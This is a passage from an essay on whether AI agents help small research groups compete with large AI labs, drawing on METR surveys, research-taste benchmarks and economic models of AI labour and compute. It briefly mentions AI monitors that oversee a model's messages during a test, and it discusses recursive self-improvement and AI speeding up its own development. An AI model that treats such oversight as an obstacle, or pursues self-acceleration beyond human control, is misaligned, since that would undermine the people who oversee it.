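In both cases, a computer can score the results. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and an optimisation problem has a number to improve. Agents can therefore try thousands of ideas without a person reading each one. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that within the company, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic gives its employees more open-ended tasks as they gain experience, so for now its agents resemble very fast junior staff.

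### How much more do people get done?

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much AI had increased both the speed and the value of their work, because the two can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed one.

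In a METR survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2. If these estimates are right, 50 people with AI do work worth as much as 70 to 100 people without it.

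These answers are probably too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated the effect of AI on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who knew about that study, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample wasn't random, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

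Large labs use the same tools, so even an accurate figure would not show that small groups are catching up. If agents double everyone's output, a lab of 300 people is as far behind a lab of 4,000 as before. Agents narrow the gap only if the small group uses them better, or if they do jobs that the small group has nobody to do.

The extra output may also be of a kind that research needs little more of. Researchers' output of code at Anthropic rose eightfold. Kwa gives two possible explanations, neither of which implies eight times as much research. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, while extra code was so little use that researchers spent most of the time they saved on other work. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, but extra code was valuable enough for researchers to write a lot more of it.

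The best evidence about a whole lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its evaluators, the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks inside the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

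The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

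Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing it would give others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

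Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, staff who really worked 12 times as fast would make algorithmic progress only 3.9 times as fast if their experiment compute stayed the same. To double the rate of progress, they would need to work about 3.5 times as fast.

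That is more than Greenblatt had expected. According to Redwood Research, he had thought it very unlikely that an earlier Claude model made Anthropic's staff as productive as working at four times their normal speed would. He had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Either agents help more than he thought, or other things also sped up Anthropic, such as the extra computing power it bought as its researchers became more productive.

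None of this shows that fewer people could have done the same work. METR found that agents mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers and made few contributions entirely on their own, though it saw signs that this would soon change.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

If agents take over coding and running experiments, people would still make the decisions that depend on research taste. Labs would then value taste more, unless agents also acquire it. Two tests published in 2026 measured different parts of research taste and got very different results.

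TasteVal, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, scores the choice of experiments as a multiplier on computing power. A model that scores 2 needs half as much chip time as the best human expert to reach the same result. Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code, so a researcher's coding skill makes no difference. Claude isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a machine. One AI monitor checks the messages sent to Claude, and another checks its replies.

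Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 on this measure across the test's problems, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Models have quickly learned to match an expert with less computing, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.

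The problems in TasteVal give quick, clear feedback, and the experts could not use AI to design their experiments. A person working with Opus 5.5 might well do better than either the model or the experts alone. Still, the result is bad for a small group whose main advantage is choosing experiments well, because any rival can use the same model.

The other test is about which problems are worth studying. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

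The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, while all the others were near the 50 percent expected from guessing. Fable 5 was also the only model that consistently did better with more computing power for thinking, rising from 48 percent at low effort to 60 percent at maximum effort. The models also made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. Some changed their preference by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals. They also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Hiding the question improved their results by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

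With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which projects would succeed. The experts agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussing the proposals. Good judgement about problems may be rare, or it may be hard for anyone to recognise, in which case a small elite group would struggle to select for it.

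Together, the tests suggest that agents will soon match good researchers at improving a number that a computer can measure, but are still poor at choosing which number to improve. Fuchi's institute and the University of Chicago's biologists went wrong in making that choice.

### More output than anyone can read

Agents may make small teams work better than large ones for another reason. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of *E* decisions. An agent can handle the routine ones, but a person has to say what they want in a fraction ν of cases that are new. People also have to check the agent's work, correct its mistakes and divide the task into pieces. If each of these costs a fixed amount of effort per decision (*v*, *c* and *d*), then:

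human effort = (ν + *v* + *c* + *d*) × *E*

A better agent reduces the human effort needed per decision, but a task twice as large still needs twice the effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of the decisions are new. An agent that gets 95 percent of the routine decisions and 30 percent of the new ones right needs 84 units of human effort per 100 decisions, where one unit is the effort of explaining one decision. A much better agent that also catches most of its own mistakes needs 36. If 80 percent of the decisions are new, the weaker agent needs 199 units, and people spend more effort correcting it than telling it what to do.

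Liang concludes that the best team size falls as agents improve, because each person produces more work that colleagues must keep up with. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project needs 400 weeks of one person's work, and each team member adds 0.04 weeks to the time everyone spends keeping up with the others. With *n* people, the project takes 400/*n* + 0.04*n* weeks. A team of 100 finishes fastest, in eight weeks, four of which go to coordination.

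Now suppose agents cut the work to 100 weeks but double the time needed to keep up, because there is twice as much to read. The fastest team has about 35 people and finishes in a little under six weeks. A team of 100 would take nine weeks, longer than it took without agents. A company with 100 people could still do at least as well as a small one, though, by splitting them into three teams and running three projects.

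Liang acknowledges that the model's main result follows directly from its assumptions, and lists conditions under which they would fail. If a computer can check the work, as Lean did for Navier–Stokes, people no longer have to. One high-level instruction may settle many smaller decisions. An agent that learned during a task would need fewer and fewer instructions, which Liang thinks is the most likely way for the model to fail.

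A small trial at Microsoft produced something like this bottleneck. Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, gave twelve researchers in three teams 100 minutes to produce a research paper with Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. An observer with each team recorded what happened to the AI's output. Of 33 recorded uses, the teams accepted one result unchanged and changed five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27.

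All three teams complained that they couldn't absorb what the AI produced. One stopped using AI to design its experiment, because a mistake at that stage would have ruined everything after it. Each person's conversation with an AI was private, so teammates could not see how the AI had reached its answers. One team received a summary full of acronyms that nobody else understood. A participant wrote that AI "is a multiplier for personal work, not team work". A program wrote a complete draft on the same problem without human help, but nobody evaluated its quality.

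The teams had only a hundred minutes to write a paper, and there were no teams without AI to compare them with, so the deadline may have caused most of the trouble. The observers may have been too busy to record every decision. But Sankaran and Banerjee also cite an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks. That supports Liang's idea that AI reduces the number of people a project needs. It doesn't show that one person with AI can match a team with AI, which is what a small lab would have to do.

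### Agents need chips

A new researcher costs a lab a salary and a desk, but an agent uses computing power for as long as it works. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a model of AI research around this fact. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does per unit of computing power. Efficiency times the computing power a lab uses to run its agents gives its supply of AI labour, *X*, measured in researchers. If the lab also has *L* human researchers and AI can do a share α of the tasks, its research capacity is:

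*R* = [α^(1/ε)*X*^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−α)^(1/ε)*L*^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

Here ε measures how easily more of one research task can make up for less of another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. When α is so high that there would be too little AI labour for each automated task, people also do some of those tasks, and capacity is *X* + *L*.

Suppose the large lab from earlier has 4,000 researchers and agents that do the work of 40,000. The small group has 300 people who are 2.5 times as good as average, so they count as 750. The table gives the small group's research capacity as a fraction of the large lab's, calculated with the formula.

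| Share of tasks agents can do | Small group has the same chips | Small group has a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Half | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 90 percent | 0.75 | 0.11 |

As agents take over more of the work, the gap between the labs depends less on their staff numbers and more on how many chips they have. Agents therefore greatly help a small group with a large lab's computing power, such as TBD Lab inside Meta, but put a start-up with a tenth as much at a disadvantage. Diminishing returns to research effort would narrow all these gaps. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Including them would widen the gap for the start-up, because its agents would have fewer chips to test their ideas on as well as fewer to run on.

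Tadepalli also explains why a rich lab can't make up for weak agents by buying more of them. Older economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so in his model adding agents doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do. While such tasks remain, people who can do them are valuable, and a small group may have enough of those people. In 80 percent of his simulations, however, efficiency limited progress more than capability did. If that is right, labs will run short of computing power for their agents before they run short of tasks the agents can do.

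Small groups may also have to use weaker agents. Anthropic had not released several of the models behind its recent gains, according to The Indian Express. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies run their models on something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. A start-up that rents its agents from a frontier lab gets them later than the lab does, and also competes with that lab.

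The large labs' advantage would grow fastest if AI improved itself strongly enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. Their estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's surveys suggest are too high, so the true figure may be further below 15 percent.
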